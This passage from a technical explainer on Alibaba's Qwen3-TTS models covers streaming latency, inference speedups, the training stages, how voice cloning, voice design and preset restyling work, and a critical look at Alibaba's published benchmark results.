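| 12Hz, 1.7B | 101, 195 and 333 ms | 0.313, 0.363 and 0.463 |
| 25Hz, 0.6B | 138, 260 and 481 ms | 0.234, 0.378 and 0.709 |
| 25Hz, 1.7B | 150, 284 and 523 ms | 0.253, 0.394 and 0.725 |

The 12Hz models start sooner in every case. The 25Hz models have to generate 16 codes before the diffusion network can begin, and their first packet contains only about 190 milliseconds of sound, compared with 320 for the 12Hz models.

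For a single request, however, the 25Hz models need less computing time per second of speech, because the 12Hz models also have to run the MTP module. To produce 80 milliseconds of sound, the larger 25Hz language model needs about 14 milliseconds and the 12Hz one needs 21. Someone making an audiobook alone who doesn't mind a short wait would gain no speed from the 12Hz design.

The order reverses under load because of the decoders. With six simultaneous requests instead of one, decoding time per packet rises from 25 to 147 milliseconds for the 25Hz models, but only from 4 to 5 for the 12Hz models. The 12Hz models' small convolutional decoder can process several requests together in almost the same time as one, which matters to a company that serves many customers from one machine.

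Most of the extra delay in the 12Hz models comes from somewhere else. The next table applies the reconstruction to both 1.7B models by subtracting the time spent generating codes from the language model's time for the first packet. For that packet, the 12Hz model generates four frames and the 25Hz model generates 16 codes.

| Requests | 12Hz: total – generation = remainder | 25Hz: total – generation = remainder |
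|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 – 84 = 13 ms | 125 – 112 = 13 ms |
| 3 | 190 – 96 = 94 ms | 222 – 128 = 94 ms |
| 6 | 328 – 128 = 200 ms | 376 – 170 = 206 ms |

The remainders are nearly the same for two models with different tokenizers, which is further evidence that the reconstruction is right. They also show that most of the delay a busy server adds comes before generation starts. Alibaba does not explain this delay, but requests probably queue while the server processes other requests' prompts.

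Diffusion models can generate speech quickly even under load. VoxCPM2, a speech model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, runs a diffusion network at every generation step. After vLLM's developers changed their software to process this stage for many requests together, a single Nvidia H20 produced 33 seconds of audio per second. They report 43 for Qwen3-TTS on two H20s. These results show how much speed depends on the software, but the tests were not matched, so the faster model can't be determined from them.

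### When streaming reached the open software

At launch, Qwen described two ways to run the models. Its own Python package takes a complete text and returns a complete recording. The other was vLLM-Omni, an extension of vLLM for models that handle sound and images as well as text. Qwen advertised "day-0 support" in vLLM-Omni but added that only offline inference worked, so users could run a script on prepared texts but could not set up a server to answer requests as they came in.

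vLLM-Omni added online serving in version 0.14.0, according to the vLLM release notes. The project's vLLM news list dates this version to February 2026. A server could now answer requests, but it still generated each recording in full before sending it.

On 9 February, VoxServe became the first of these projects to announce full streaming for all three types of model, with text going in and audio coming out piece by piece. In its demonstration, the first audio arrived after 40 milliseconds on an H100, another data-centre processor. That is less than half of Alibaba's advertised delay, though the announcement omits the size of the first piece of audio.

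vLLM-Omni's developers added streaming audio to their code on 26 February, five weeks after the launch. In a test by JuanPZuluaga, the server had previously taken about five seconds to return anything for a sentence of 16 words. With streaming, the first data arrived after about 15 milliseconds, but the whole clip still took 4.4 to 5.6 seconds. The 15 milliseconds is the time to the first byte from the server, which may not be audio, so it is not comparable with Alibaba's 97. JuanPZuluaga also generated ten clips with and without streaming and found the audio identical.

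According to the vLLM release notes, version 0.16.0 introduced the feature along with faster decoding. The current instructions, vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3-TTS-12Hz-1.7B-CustomVoice*, cover streaming for CustomVoice, VoiceDesign and Base on a single Nvidia graphics processor. A server can load only one model at a time, so an operator has to restart it to switch from preset voices to cloning.

*Speech Generation on vLLM-Omni* compares three ways of running the 1.7B CustomVoice model on an H200, one request at a time. Transformers, the first in the table, is a standard software library for running AI models.

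| Software | Wait for first audio | Time for whole clip | RTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 15.5 s | 15.5 s | 2.64 |
| vLLM-Omni without streaming | 0.73 s | 0.73 s | 0.124 |
| vLLM-Omni with streaming | 0.064 s | 0.94 s | 0.160 |

Even this expensive processor was too slow for live speech with the standard library. Streaming cut the wait to 64 milliseconds but increased the total computing time by almost 30%, partly because the software decodes some frames again to join the pieces smoothly. Leaving streaming off is more efficient for recordings that nobody is waiting to hear.

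The 64-millisecond wait also depends on a small first packet. When the server is lightly loaded, vLLM-Omni sends the first two frames as soon as they are ready, half as many as in Alibaba's test. When the server is busy, the first packet grows to as many as 16 frames. With ten requests at once, the wait rose to 425 milliseconds.

vLLM's developers later tested voice cloning with heavier loads on two H20 processors. The average wait for the first audio was 71 milliseconds for one request, 269 for eight, 451 for 16 and 1,128 for 64.

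Some requests wait much longer than the average. In a separate benchmark with 64 simultaneous requests, 1% waited at least 5.6 seconds for their first audio, even after the developers had improved the software. The improvements raised the two processors' combined output from 26.6 to 42.9 seconds of audio per second. Each request still received an average of only 0.67 seconds of audio per second, including the initial wait, so the load was probably too high for everyone to listen without interruptions.

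Before these improvements, one processor was busy 14% of the time and the other 6%. When idle, they were waiting for the surrounding Python code, which prepared each request separately at every step.

### Speed on ordinary hardware

The same problem affects people who run the models at home. According to *Faster Qwen3-TTS*, each frame requires about 500 small operations on the graphics processor, and Python starts them one by one, so the processor spends more time waiting for instructions than calculating. The package uses CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a series of operations and replays it with one command.

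The table shows results for cloning with the 1.7B model. The original page gives speed as seconds of audio per second of computing, so the RTFs here are the inverse of its figures.

| Hardware | RTF before | RTF with CUDA graphs | First audio before | First audio with CUDA graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (high-end gaming card) | 1.22 | 0.24 | 850 ms | 174 ms |
| RTX 4060 (mid-range gaming card) | 4.35 | 0.55 | 2,905 ms | 460 ms |
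| DGX Spark (desktop AI computer) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 661 ms | 400 ms |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 5.46 | 0.92 | 3,573 ms | 693 ms |
| H100 (data-centre processor) | 2.28 | 0.30 | 1,525 ms | 241 ms |

Without the package, only the DGX Spark kept up with live speech, and it barely did. The RTX 4060 needed more than 43 seconds to produce ten seconds of audio. With CUDA graphs, all five machines generated audio faster than it plays. The "before" delays come from slower streaming code written by outside developers, because Qwen's own code cannot stream.

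In the unmodified version, the 0.6B and 1.7B models had the same RTF on both gaming cards, as would be expected if the time goes into starting operations rather than doing the calculations. With CUDA graphs, the smaller model was somewhat faster, at 0.21 instead of 0.24 on the RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 was also faster than the far more expensive H100, which the developer attributes to the RTX 4090's higher clock speed. The H100 is built to process many requests together, but this test used one at a time.

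These delays are for a first packet of eight frames, twice as many as in Alibaba's test. At an RTF of 0.24, the RTX 4090 takes about 19 milliseconds per frame, so a four-frame packet would arrive roughly 76 milliseconds earlier, after about 100 milliseconds. By this estimate, Alibaba's figure of 101 milliseconds for the 1.7B model is realistic on a good gaming card with the right software.

Smaller packets shorten the wait but take more computing, since the software has to call the decoder more often. The Jetson results for the 0.6B model show how far this can go:

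| Frames per packet | First audio | RTF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 ms | 1.33 |
| 2 | 266 ms | 0.96 |
| 4 | 362 ms | 0.80 |
| 8 | 556 ms | 0.72 |
| 12 | 753 ms | 0.69 |

With one frame per packet, the first sound arrives soonest, but the device then falls behind and playback has gaps. Two frames is the smallest packet that works on this device.

The GitHub user dukenewcombe has published results for an older card, the RTX 3090, alongside a modified copy of Qwen's code. With the 1.7B CustomVoice model, the standard software had an average RTF of 0.97. Adding FlashAttention 2, which speeds up part of the calculation, reduced it to 0.87, and vLLM-Omni reached 0.83. dukenewcombe also advertises an RTF of 0.65 to 0.70, but only as the expected result of combining several optimisations.

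The RTX 3090 thus appears faster with unmodified software than the newer RTX 4090, which had an RTF of 1.22 in the other test. This is probably because the tests used different models, texts and software settings, rather than because of the cards themselves. The speed of the computer's main processor also matters when the graphics processor is mostly waiting. Results from separate tests are therefore a poor guide to which card to buy.

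Developers who rewrote more of the software have reported shorter delays. In *I Made a Single CUDA Kernel Speak*, Kumar reports producing the first audio in 50 milliseconds, with an RTF of 0.17, on an RTX 5090, after a first attempt that took almost 36 seconds. In *How we made a text-to-speech model respond in sub-50 ms*, a Hacker News discussion, a developer reports the same 50 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 with around ten requests at once.

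Computers without a suitable graphics processor are probably too slow for live speech. The modified copy of Qwen's code lists an expected RTF of 2.5 to 3.0 for the 0.6B Base model on an Intel i5-1240P laptop processor, so ten seconds of audio would take 25 to 30 seconds to generate.

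## How was it trained, and how does it copy, design and restyle voices?

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes six training stages, three of pre-training and three of post-training, in less than a page. The description covers the order and purpose of the stages but includes few quantities and omits where the recordings came from.

### Pre-training on five million hours of speech

Alibaba built Qwen3-TTS on its Qwen3 language models, which had already learned from large amounts of text. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the speech codes that go with a text. For each frame of a real recording, it assigns a probability to every possible code, and training raises the probability of the code that occurs in the recording. The penalty is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right code. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

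Both the backbone and the MTP module make such predictions, and Alibaba does not publish how it weighted them. For a much smaller job, the Hugging Face user vadimbelsky does. *Fine Tuning Qwen3-TTS-12Hz-1.7B/0.6B-Base* documents how this developer added Emirati Arabic to the larger Base model, using

loss = backbone loss + 0.3 × MTP loss

The lower weight on the second term probably reflects that the first code of each frame mainly carries the words.

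In the first stage, Alibaba trained the model on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. At 12.5 frames per second, that is more than 225 billion frames, or 3.6 trillion codes. This stage was meant to teach it a "monotonic mapping" from text to speech, which means reading the words in order, without skipping or repeating any.

A collection this large inevitably contains poor recordings and wrong transcripts. A model trained on them can hallucinate, producing sounds or words that are not in the text. For the second stage, Alibaba sorted its data by quality and continued training on the better part. Alibaba says this stage reduced hallucinations and made the speech sound much better, but doesn't say how much data it used or what criteria it used to select it.

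The third stage raised the maximum length of a training example from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens and gave long recordings a larger share of the data. In the 12Hz models, one frame takes up one position in the backbone's input, so the limits in minutes are:

8,192 / 12.5 = 655 seconds, or about 11 minutes

32,768 / 12.5 = 2,621 seconds, or about 44 minutes

The 25Hz models use twice as many positions per second, so their limits are about 5½ minutes before the third stage and 22 minutes after it. A ten-minute speech fits into one pass only after the third stage.

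These are upper bounds because instructions and the reference recording also take up positions, as does the text when the software feeds it in all at once. At three or four tokens per second of English speech, that text reduces the 44 minutes to about 34. The speech may also get worse before it reaches that limit, and Alibaba itself claims only "over 10 minutes".

Users may also encounter a lower limit in the software. Qwen's benchmark notes list a maximum of 2,048 new tokens for all models, which is 2 minutes 44 seconds of speech from a 12Hz model. The notes mention no exception for the ten-minute test, but it must have used a higher limit or joined several pieces.

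### Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Pre-training rewards a model for imitating its data, including the dull or clumsy parts. Post-training pushes it towards the speech that people prefer.

Alibaba started with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For one text, the developers take two generated clips and find out which one people like better. Training then makes the preferred clip more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In the standard form of the method, if w is the preferred clip, l the rejected one, p the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the frozen copy, then

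loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))])

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start, the two models are the same, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred clip becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket rises to 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The method is called "direct" because it doesn't need a separate model to predict which clips listeners would prefer. It can improve qualities that have no simple formula, such as natural intonation.

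The next stage used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a reinforcement learning method that the Qwen team itself developed. The model generates a group of clips for the same input, and a program scores each one by fixed rules. Each clip's advantage is then

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the score is minus the number of wrong words, and four clips of a long passage have 0, 0, 4 and 12 wrong words, an average of 4. The two perfect clips get an advantage of 0.82, the third gets 0 and the last gets −1.63. Training makes the first two more likely and the last one less likely. GSPO compares the old and new probabilities of a whole clip instead of treating each code separately, which suits speech because most errors show up only in the finished sentence.

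Alibaba does not disclose the actual rules, so counting wrong words is only a made-up example. If the rules included the word error rate, Alibaba trained the model directly on the measure that its main benchmarks use, and a low rate would be weaker evidence of good speech. Alibaba says it avoided overfitting to measures based on speech recognition, but it reports no comparison of the models with and without this stage.

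The last stage was a "lightweight" fine-tuning of the base model on particular speakers. It produced the preset voices of CustomVoice and, according to Alibaba, made the speech more natural and easier to control.

The released Base models have probably been through at least one of the first two post-training stages, since Alibaba attributes the 1.7B Base model's English benchmark result to post-training. By contrast, language models called "Base" have usually only been pre-trained.

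### What Alibaba has not disclosed

Alibaba does not say in the technical report or Alibaba Cloud's launch post where the five million hours of recordings came from, or whether the speakers consented.

Alibaba also doesn't give the number of hours per language, which would help explain why the models do better in some languages than in others. It doesn't say how many comparisons it used for DPO or describe the listeners. Nor does it say who wrote the voice descriptions used in training, or whether software produced them. The nine preset speakers are anonymous and could be actors or synthetic voices. The introduction to the technical report has a placeholder "x" instead of the number of speakers.

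Without a list of sources, outsiders also cannot verify that the cloning is "zero-shot", meaning that the speaker was absent from the training data. Most private individuals probably were absent, but public figures and the speakers in public test sets may not have been.

### How Base clones a voice

The Base models can clone a voice in two ways. The first gives the model only a speaker embedding computed from the reference recording. The second, in-context cloning, also gives it the recording itself, as codes, and a transcript.

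#### The speaker embedding

A small network called the speaker encoder, which Alibaba trained together with the backbone, computes the embedding. It follows ECAPA-TDNN, a design originally developed for checking a speaker's identity. Mastrapasqua describes its inner workings in *Extending Qwen3-TTS*, after rebuilding it from scratch in C.

The encoder first turns the recording into a mel-spectrogram with 128 frequency bands and about 94 time steps per second. For a 30-second clip, that makes some 360,000 numbers. Several layers then look for patterns at different time scales and describe each step with 1,536 features. The next layer removes the time dimension. If hₜ is the value of a feature at step t and wₜ is the weight the network gives to that step, with all the weights adding up to 1, the layer computes

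mean: m = Σ wₜ hₜ

spread: s = √(Σ wₜ (hₜ − m)²)

The weights make the most informative moments count more. Mastrapasqua gives the example of long vowels, which reveal more about a person's vocal tract than silence does. A final layer turns the 3,072 means and spreads into the embedding, which has 1,024 numbers in the 0.6B model and 2,048 in the 1.7B model.

Shuffling the time steps at this point would leave both sums unchanged, so the embedding loses the order of the sounds, and with it the words, pauses and melody of each sentence. That is why it needs no transcript. It is the same size for three seconds of audio as for thirty, and the larger version takes up about 4 KB at the models' usual precision.

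Mastrapasqua warns that the embedding also picks up background music, room noise and a second speaker. An experiment by Ronacher also suggests that it captures more than the voice. To test whether embeddings could be used to detect when he was speaking in a podcast, he cut the audio into two-second windows and compared each window's embedding with one from a reference clip of his voice. This did not work at all when the clip came from a conference talk, but when he used 20 seconds from the start of the same podcast episode, the method labelled 98% of the rest correctly.

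The voice was the same in both references, but the microphone and the room were different. An ECAPA model trained specifically to recognise speakers still found him in 97% of the windows when given the conference clip. The difference in training is a likely explanation. A recognition model learns to ignore the room, while Alibaba's encoder learned to help predict audio codes, which also capture the room's sound. This was one speaker and one podcast, but a clone made from a hollow-sounding recording may sound hollow too.

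#### In-context cloning

Language models can pick up a pattern from an example in their input without further training. In-context cloning uses this ability by presenting the recording as the start of a reading that the model has to finish.

Suppose the recording contains the sentence "Good morning, everyone" and the user wants to hear "The train leaves at nine." The software joins the two sentences into one text. It then gives the model the recording's codes as if the model had just generated them. Those codes already cover the first sentence, so the most likely next codes are those for "The train", in the same voice and manner. Afterwards, the software removes the original recording from the start of the audio.

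The transcript tells the model which words are spoken in the existing audio. Without it, the model would receive the text "The train leaves at nine" with a recording of someone saying "good morning." It could easily treat the recording as part of the requested sentence and then drop or garble words. An inaccurate transcript causes a milder form of the same problem. The unofficial software guide *voice cloning* therefore advises users to check that the transcript matches the recording exactly.

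Three seconds of recording yield 37 or 38 frames, which contain about 600 codes. Unlike the embedding, the codes keep the order of events, so they show the model how the person speeds up, pauses and ends a sentence. By default, Base uses both the codes and the embedding.

| | Embedding only | In-context cloning |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | One list of numbers | The same list, the recording's codes and the transcript |
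| Transcript | Not needed | Required |
| What carries over | The general sound of the voice and recording | Also rhythm, pauses and intonation |
| Extra input for a three-second recording | One position | About 38 positions, plus the transcript |

According to the technical report, the embedding allows real-time cloning, while in-context cloning better preserves the way a person speaks. Qwen warns that quality may drop with the embedding alone, and outside tests, covered later, measured the difference. The embedding is still useful when the user has no transcript, perhaps because the speaker uses a language the user does not understand.

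The recording does not have to be good. Ronacher got a usable clone from 28 seconds of his conference talk, cut between two pauses and transcribed by software. He observes that such a clone could easily fool someone's grandmother over a poor phone line. The unofficial guide recommends a clean recording of one person speaking normally, and suggests trying five to ten seconds instead of three if the result is disappointing.

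In-context cloning also copies the mood of the recording, so a user who wants the clone to sound angry needs an angry recording. Base has no other documented way to control delivery.

### How VoiceDesign follows a description

With VoiceDesign, the software places the user's description before the text to be spoken, in ChatML, the format Qwen's chat models use to separate instructions from other text. By training on speech paired with such descriptions, the model learned which codes tend to follow which wording. Because it was developed from a text model, it can also draw on what that model had learned about language. For example, the phrase "like someone reading aloud to a friend", which Ronacher used, suggests a relaxed pace and a soft voice without naming any acoustic property.

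Descriptions can cover the speaker, the delivery or both. Ronacher asked for a man in his forties with a warm, medium-low voice. One of Qwen's examples specifies only the delivery, disbelief with a touch of panic, so the model determines the speaker's age and sex.

To help with complicated descriptions, Alibaba added what it calls a "thinking pattern" and switched it on at random during training, which probably lets the finished model work with or without it. Alibaba doesn't explain what the pattern contains or give an example. In language models, "thinking" usually means writing out intermediate steps before answering, so the pattern might be a plan for the voice.

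The released models' vocabulary includes markers that open and close a thinking block. In vadimbelsky's Arabic version, that block contains only a language label. If the thinking pattern consists only of this label, it involves no reasoning about the voice description. Alibaba partly credits the pattern for the model's success in voice design, but does not report how the model scores without it.

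#### From a description to a whole script

A description never determines a voice completely. Thousands of people would fit "a man in his forties with a warm voice", and the model picks its codes partly at random. Generating each line of a story separately from the same description could therefore make the character sound like several different people. The workaround mentioned earlier, using VoiceDesign once and then switching to Base, avoids this. Qwen's own example goes like this:

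1. The user describes a 17-year-old tenor who is gaining confidence but still tightens his vowels when nervous. The user also writes a short line for him, in which he stammers that someone has dropped a calculus notebook.
2. VoiceDesign generates the line. If the voice is wrong, the user changes the description or simply tries again. A clip of six seconds would consist of 75 frames, or 1,200 codes.
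3. The user gives the clip and its text to Base, which computes the speaker embedding and the codes. The software saves them with the text as a reusable prompt.
4. For every further line, Base starts from the saved prompt. In the example, the boy offers to compare homework answers and then makes an awkward compliment about titration technique.

This route suits in-context cloning because the user wrote the line and so already has an exact transcript. It also doesn't need a real person's voice as a reference. Repeating the fourth step takes little computation because the software doesn't have to analyse the clip again.

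The drawback is that the nervous clip makes every line sound somewhat nervous. The user could design a second, calmer clip, but VoiceDesign accepts only text and can't return to the earlier voice, so the second clip might sound like a different boy. The preset voices are easier to work with for a character who has to whisper in one scene and shout in the next.

### How CustomVoice restyles a preset voice

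With CustomVoice, the user picks one of the nine named speakers and can add an instruction, which the software again places before the text. The name determines the voice, so the instruction only has to change the delivery, for example by making Vivian sound furious. The next section covers benchmarks of how well the model follows instructions.

A preset voice is a list of numbers, just like the embedding of a cloned voice. The model's backbone has a table that assigns a list of numbers to each code or special marker, and nine rows of this table belong to the preset speakers. *Qwen3-TTS preset voice embeddings*, a dataset on Hugging Face, contains these nine rows, copied from the 1.7B model. Each row has 2,048 numbers, and all nine fit into a file of about 37 KB. The dataset's documentation explains how to pass a row to Base in place of a speaker embedding, so users can generate speech in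 the preset voices without downloading CustomVoice.

Alibaba also fine-tuned the rest of the model on the chosen speakers, so the quality of the presets does not come from the rows alone. For the preset Aiden, it used recordings in only one language, yet the voice can speak all ten. The model had already learned the sounds of the other languages in pre-training, and apparently kept them separate from the speaker's identity.

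Developers can add a custom voice in a similar way. The official instructions, which vadimbelsky reproduces, call for a set of recordings with transcripts and recommend using the same reference recording for every example. This recording supplies the speaker embedding. After training, the software writes the embedding into the table under a new name, so the user can select the voice like a preset. The instructions cover only one speaker per model.

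For Emirati Arabic, vadimbelsky had to add a language as well as a speaker. The new language label started as the average of all the existing ones, a better starting point for training than random numbers. vadimbelsky then trained all of the model's parameters except the speaker encoder's, in ten passes over the data.

### Blending voices and directing a clone

A voice is a list of numbers, so users can do arithmetic on it. Ronacher wanted a game narrator that did not sound like every other AI voice, and in October 2026 described several techniques that are not in the official instructions.

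#### Averaging two voices

Ronacher computed the embedding of his own voice from the conference clip and a second one from a voice he had made with VoiceDesign. He then took weighted averages. If a and b are the two embeddings and t is the share of the second voice, the blend is

m = (1 − t) × a + t × b

An average of two lists that point in different directions is shorter than the originals. With a = (10, 0), b = (0, 10) and t = 0.5, the result is (5, 5), which has a length of 7.1 instead of 10. The backbone would then receive a weaker signal than it does for an ordinary voice, so Ronacher stretched each blend to the average of the two original lengths, weighted by the same t, which gives (7.1, 7.1) here.

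He made eleven blends of the same sentence. As the share of the other voice increased, the result soon stopped sounding like him, though it kept some of his features. Blending worked better when the two recordings sounded similar. His clip came from a lapel microphone and sounded rather hollow, which fits the evidence that the embedding also captures recording conditions.

A blend exists only as numbers, so Ronacher made a reference recording by having the model read a text in the blended voice and saving the audio. The new clip's embedding didn't exactly match the blend, but a single audio file is easier to store and reuse.

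#### Giving instructions to a cloned voice

Ronacher also found a workaround for the lack of a documented tool for directing a cloned voice. Base and CustomVoice both take the speaker as an embedding, a single list of numbers inserted at the same place in the backbone's input. Base computes the embedding with a speaker encoder, while CustomVoice has no encoder and takes it from a table of presets. Because the models are otherwise nearly identical, Ronacher computed the embedding with Base and passed it to CustomVoice in place of a preset, along with an instruction such as "whisper".

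This route uses the recording's embedding but not its codes. It loses the rhythm and intonation that in-context cloning preserves, but allows control over the delivery.

Mastrapasqua tried the same transfer and was less satisfied with the embedding alone. He found that the weights of the two models are almost perfectly aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9999 per layer, but that 87% of the individual values differ slightly and these differences build up during generation. He therefore made larger voice files that also replace some or all of CustomVoice's weights with those of Base. To compare them, he scored how closely each resulting mel-spectrogram matched the one from Base, with 1 being a perfect match.

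| What the voice file contains | Size for the 0.6B model | Match with Base | Follows instructions (1.7B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker embedding only | 4 KB | Not measured; the voice drifts | No |
| Embedding and parts of the input layers | 16 MB | 0.71 | No |
| Embedding and all weight differences | 785 MB | 1.000 | Yes |

The first row conflicts with Ronacher's method. Mastrapasqua's standard may explain part of the disagreement. Matching Base's spectrogram is much harder than keeping the same voice, because a slightly longer pause lowers the score even if the speaker sounds identical. His verdict that the voice drifts rests on listening instead, but it is one person's impression.

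In the last row, adding every weight difference turns CustomVoice back into Base, which is why the outputs match exactly. Mastrapasqua says Base cannot combine a clone with instructions because Alibaba never trained it on both together. But if his largest file really makes a cloned voice sound sad or cheerful on request, then Base must be able to follow instructions to some extent, and the feature is missing mainly because the official software limits what users can enter.

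## What do Alibaba's own benchmark results show?

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes six tests of generated speech. In most of them, Alibaba's larger released models made fewer errors than the rivals it chose, or nearly as few. But some of the report's headline claims rely on unreleased models, and some figures in the text differ from those in the tables. Software scored all six tests without human listeners, although the abstract refers to "subjective" benchmarks.

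Unless otherwise stated, the Qwen3-TTS figures below are for the released 12Hz models with 1.7 billion parameters.

### Cloning in Chinese and English

Seed-TTS is a public test set from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It has about 2,000 Chinese and 1,000 English samples, each with two recordings of the same person. The model clones the voice in the first recording and reads out the text of the second. Speech recognisers, Paraformer for Chinese and Whisper for English, transcribe the cloned speech. They also transcribe the second recording to provide a score for real speech. The scores for real speech below come from *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company MiniMax on its speech model.

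| System | WER, Chinese | WER, English |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.25% | 2.14% |
| Seed-TTS (ByteDance's model) | 1.12% | 2.25% |
| MiniMax-Speech | 0.83% | 1.65% |
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.71% | 1.45% |
| Qwen3-TTS 12Hz, 1.7B | 0.77% | 1.24% |
| Qwen3-TTS 12Hz, 0.6B | 0.92% | 1.32% |
| Qwen3-TTS 25Hz, 1.7B (unreleased) | 1.10% | 1.49% |

Qwen3-TTS had the lowest WER on this benchmark in English, but in Chinese Alibaba's CosyVoice 3 was ahead by 0.06 percentage points, or six characters in 10,000. Hu and colleagues claim the lowest WER without limiting the claim to English. Alibaba Cloud's announcement makes the narrower, correct claim that Qwen3-TTS beat MiniMax and Seed-TTS in both languages.

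Much of CosyVoice 3's score comes from reinforcement learning. In *CosyVoice 3*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe rewarding the model for speech codes from which a recogniser-like network can recover the text. This training cut the larger model's error rate from 1.12% to 0.71% in Chinese and from 2.21% to 1.45% in English. Speaker similarity fell slightly, from 0.781 to 0.775 in Chinese and from 0.720 to 0.695 in English. A developer can therefore improve its score on this test considerably by training for the recogniser. How far this applies to Qwen3-TTS is unclear, because Alibaba has not disclosed its reward rules.

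Qwen3-TTS has a lower error rate than the real recordings, but this doesn't mean that it speaks better than people do. Real speakers have accents and swallow syllables, so a speech recogniser can get words wrong that a listener would understand. Once the error rate is below the human score, a further drop may mean only that the voice is easier for the recogniser to transcribe.

Alibaba published no similarity scores for Qwen3-TTS on Seed-TTS, although several rivals published theirs. ByteDance's model, for example, scored 0.796 in Chinese and 0.762 in English. The omission matters because Alibaba's evidence on how closely the clones match the original voices comes from a different test with only two speakers per language, while the Chinese part of Seed-TTS alone has about 1,000.

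### Ten languages against MiniMax and ElevenLabs

MiniMax built that test for its own paper. It has 100 sentences per language, and the model reads 50 in one man's cloned voice and 50 in one woman's. The reference recordings come from Common Voice, a public collection that volunteers contribute to. MiniMax covered 24 languages, and Alibaba used the ten that Qwen3-TTS supports. The ElevenLabs model is Multilingual v2.

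| Language | WER: Qwen3-TTS | MiniMax | ElevenLabs | Similarity: Qwen3-TTS | MiniMax | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.93% | 2.25% | 16.03% | 0.799 | 0.780 | 0.677 |
| English | 0.93% | 2.16% | 2.34% | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.613 |
| German | 1.24% | 1.91% | 0.57% | 0.775 | 0.733 | 0.614 |
| Italian | 0.95% | 1.54% | 1.74% | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.579 |
| Portuguese | 1.53% | 1.88% | 1.33% | 0.817 | 0.805 | 0.711 |
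| Spanish | 1.13% | 1.03% | 1.08% | 0.814 | 0.762 | 0.615 |
| Japanese | 3.82% | 3.52% | 10.65% | 0.788 | 0.776 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 1.76% | 1.75% | 1.87% | 0.799 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| French | 2.86% | 4.10% | 5.22% | 0.714 | 0.628 | 0.535 |
| Russian | 3.21% | 4.28% | 3.88% | 0.792 | 0.761 | 0.676 |
| Average | 1.83% | 2.44% | 4.47% | 0.789 | 0.748 | 0.646 |

The ten unrounded error rates for Qwen3-TTS average 1.8345%, which rounds to the 1.835% in Alibaba Cloud's announcement. The average similarity of 0.789 also matches the announcement.

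Two languages account for most of the ElevenLabs figure. Its ten error rates add up to 44.70, of which Chinese and Japanese contribute 26.67, or 60%. Over the other eight languages the averages are much closer:

Qwen3-TTS: 13.59 / 8 = 1.70%

ElevenLabs: 18.03 / 8 = 2.25%

MiniMax: 18.65 / 8 = 2.33%

Qwen3-TTS still leads, but its advantage over ElevenLabs shrinks from 2.64 percentage points to 0.55, and ElevenLabs moves ahead of MiniMax.

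Hu and colleagues claim that Qwen3-TTS has the lowest error rate in six of the ten languages, counting the best of four Qwen3-TTS models in each language. Two of the four are unreleased. The 1.7B model alone beats both rivals in five languages: Chinese, English, Italian, French and Russian. The sixth is Korean, where the 0.6B model's error rate was 1.741% and MiniMax's was 1.747%. A hundred sentences probably contain 1,000 to 2,000 words, so one misread word changes the rate by 0.05 to 0.1 points, much more than the 0.006-point difference in Korean.

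The 1.7B model does have the highest similarity in all ten languages, as claimed. The 0.6B model has almost the same average similarity, 0.790, but falls behind MiniMax in Portuguese. The 0.6B model's average error rate on this test is 2.39%, which is higher than the 1.7B model's and close to MiniMax's.

Alibaba seems to have copied its rivals' scores instead of running their models. The scores all match those in *MiniMax-Speech* to the last digit, which means that MiniMax measured its competitor's model as well as its own. MiniMax also cloned the voices without a transcript of the reference recording. When it added the transcript in its own English Seed-TTS test, similarity rose from 0.692 to 0.738, but the error rate also rose, from 1.65% to 1.90%. Alibaba does not say which cloning method it used for Qwen3-TTS. If it used the default, which includes the transcript, the comparison favours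 Qwen3-TTS on similarity and MiniMax on errors. Qwen3-TTS's average similarity lead of 0.041 is close to the 0.046 that MiniMax gained by adding a transcript in English.

The rivals' scores date from May 2025, and both companies have since improved their models. In July 2026, Alibaba's Tongyi Lab compared newer versions with Qwen3-TTS on CV3-Eval, a harder test whose reference recordings may contain background noise or long silences. Averaged over the same ten languages, Qwen3-TTS had an error rate of 4.86%, which gave it no lead over ElevenLabs v3 (4.85%) or MiniMax-Speech-2.8-HD (4.64%). ElevenLabs had previously done poorly in Chinese and Japanese, but its error rates in those languages were now 4.46% and 5.71%.

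The published results also contain a small copying error. Qwen's project page lists the same error rates for the two 25Hz cloning models in Korean as in French, 2.852% and 2.631%. The technical report gives the Korean rates as 2.458% and 2.695%.

### Cloning a voice into another language

Another part of CV3-Eval tests voice cloning across four languages, using a reference recording in one language and a text in another. Each pair of error rates below lists Qwen3-TTS first and CosyVoice 3 second.

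| Language of the text | Chinese voice | English voice | Japanese voice | Korean voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | – | 4.77 / 5.09% | 3.43 / 3.05% | 1.08 / 1.06% |
| English | 2.77 / 2.98% | – | 3.04 / 4.20% | 3.09 / 4.19% |
| Japanese | 8.40 / 7.08% | 7.21 / 6.80% | – | 3.67 / 3.93% |
| Korean | 4.82 / 14.4% | 5.14 / 5.87% | 5.59 / 7.92% | – |

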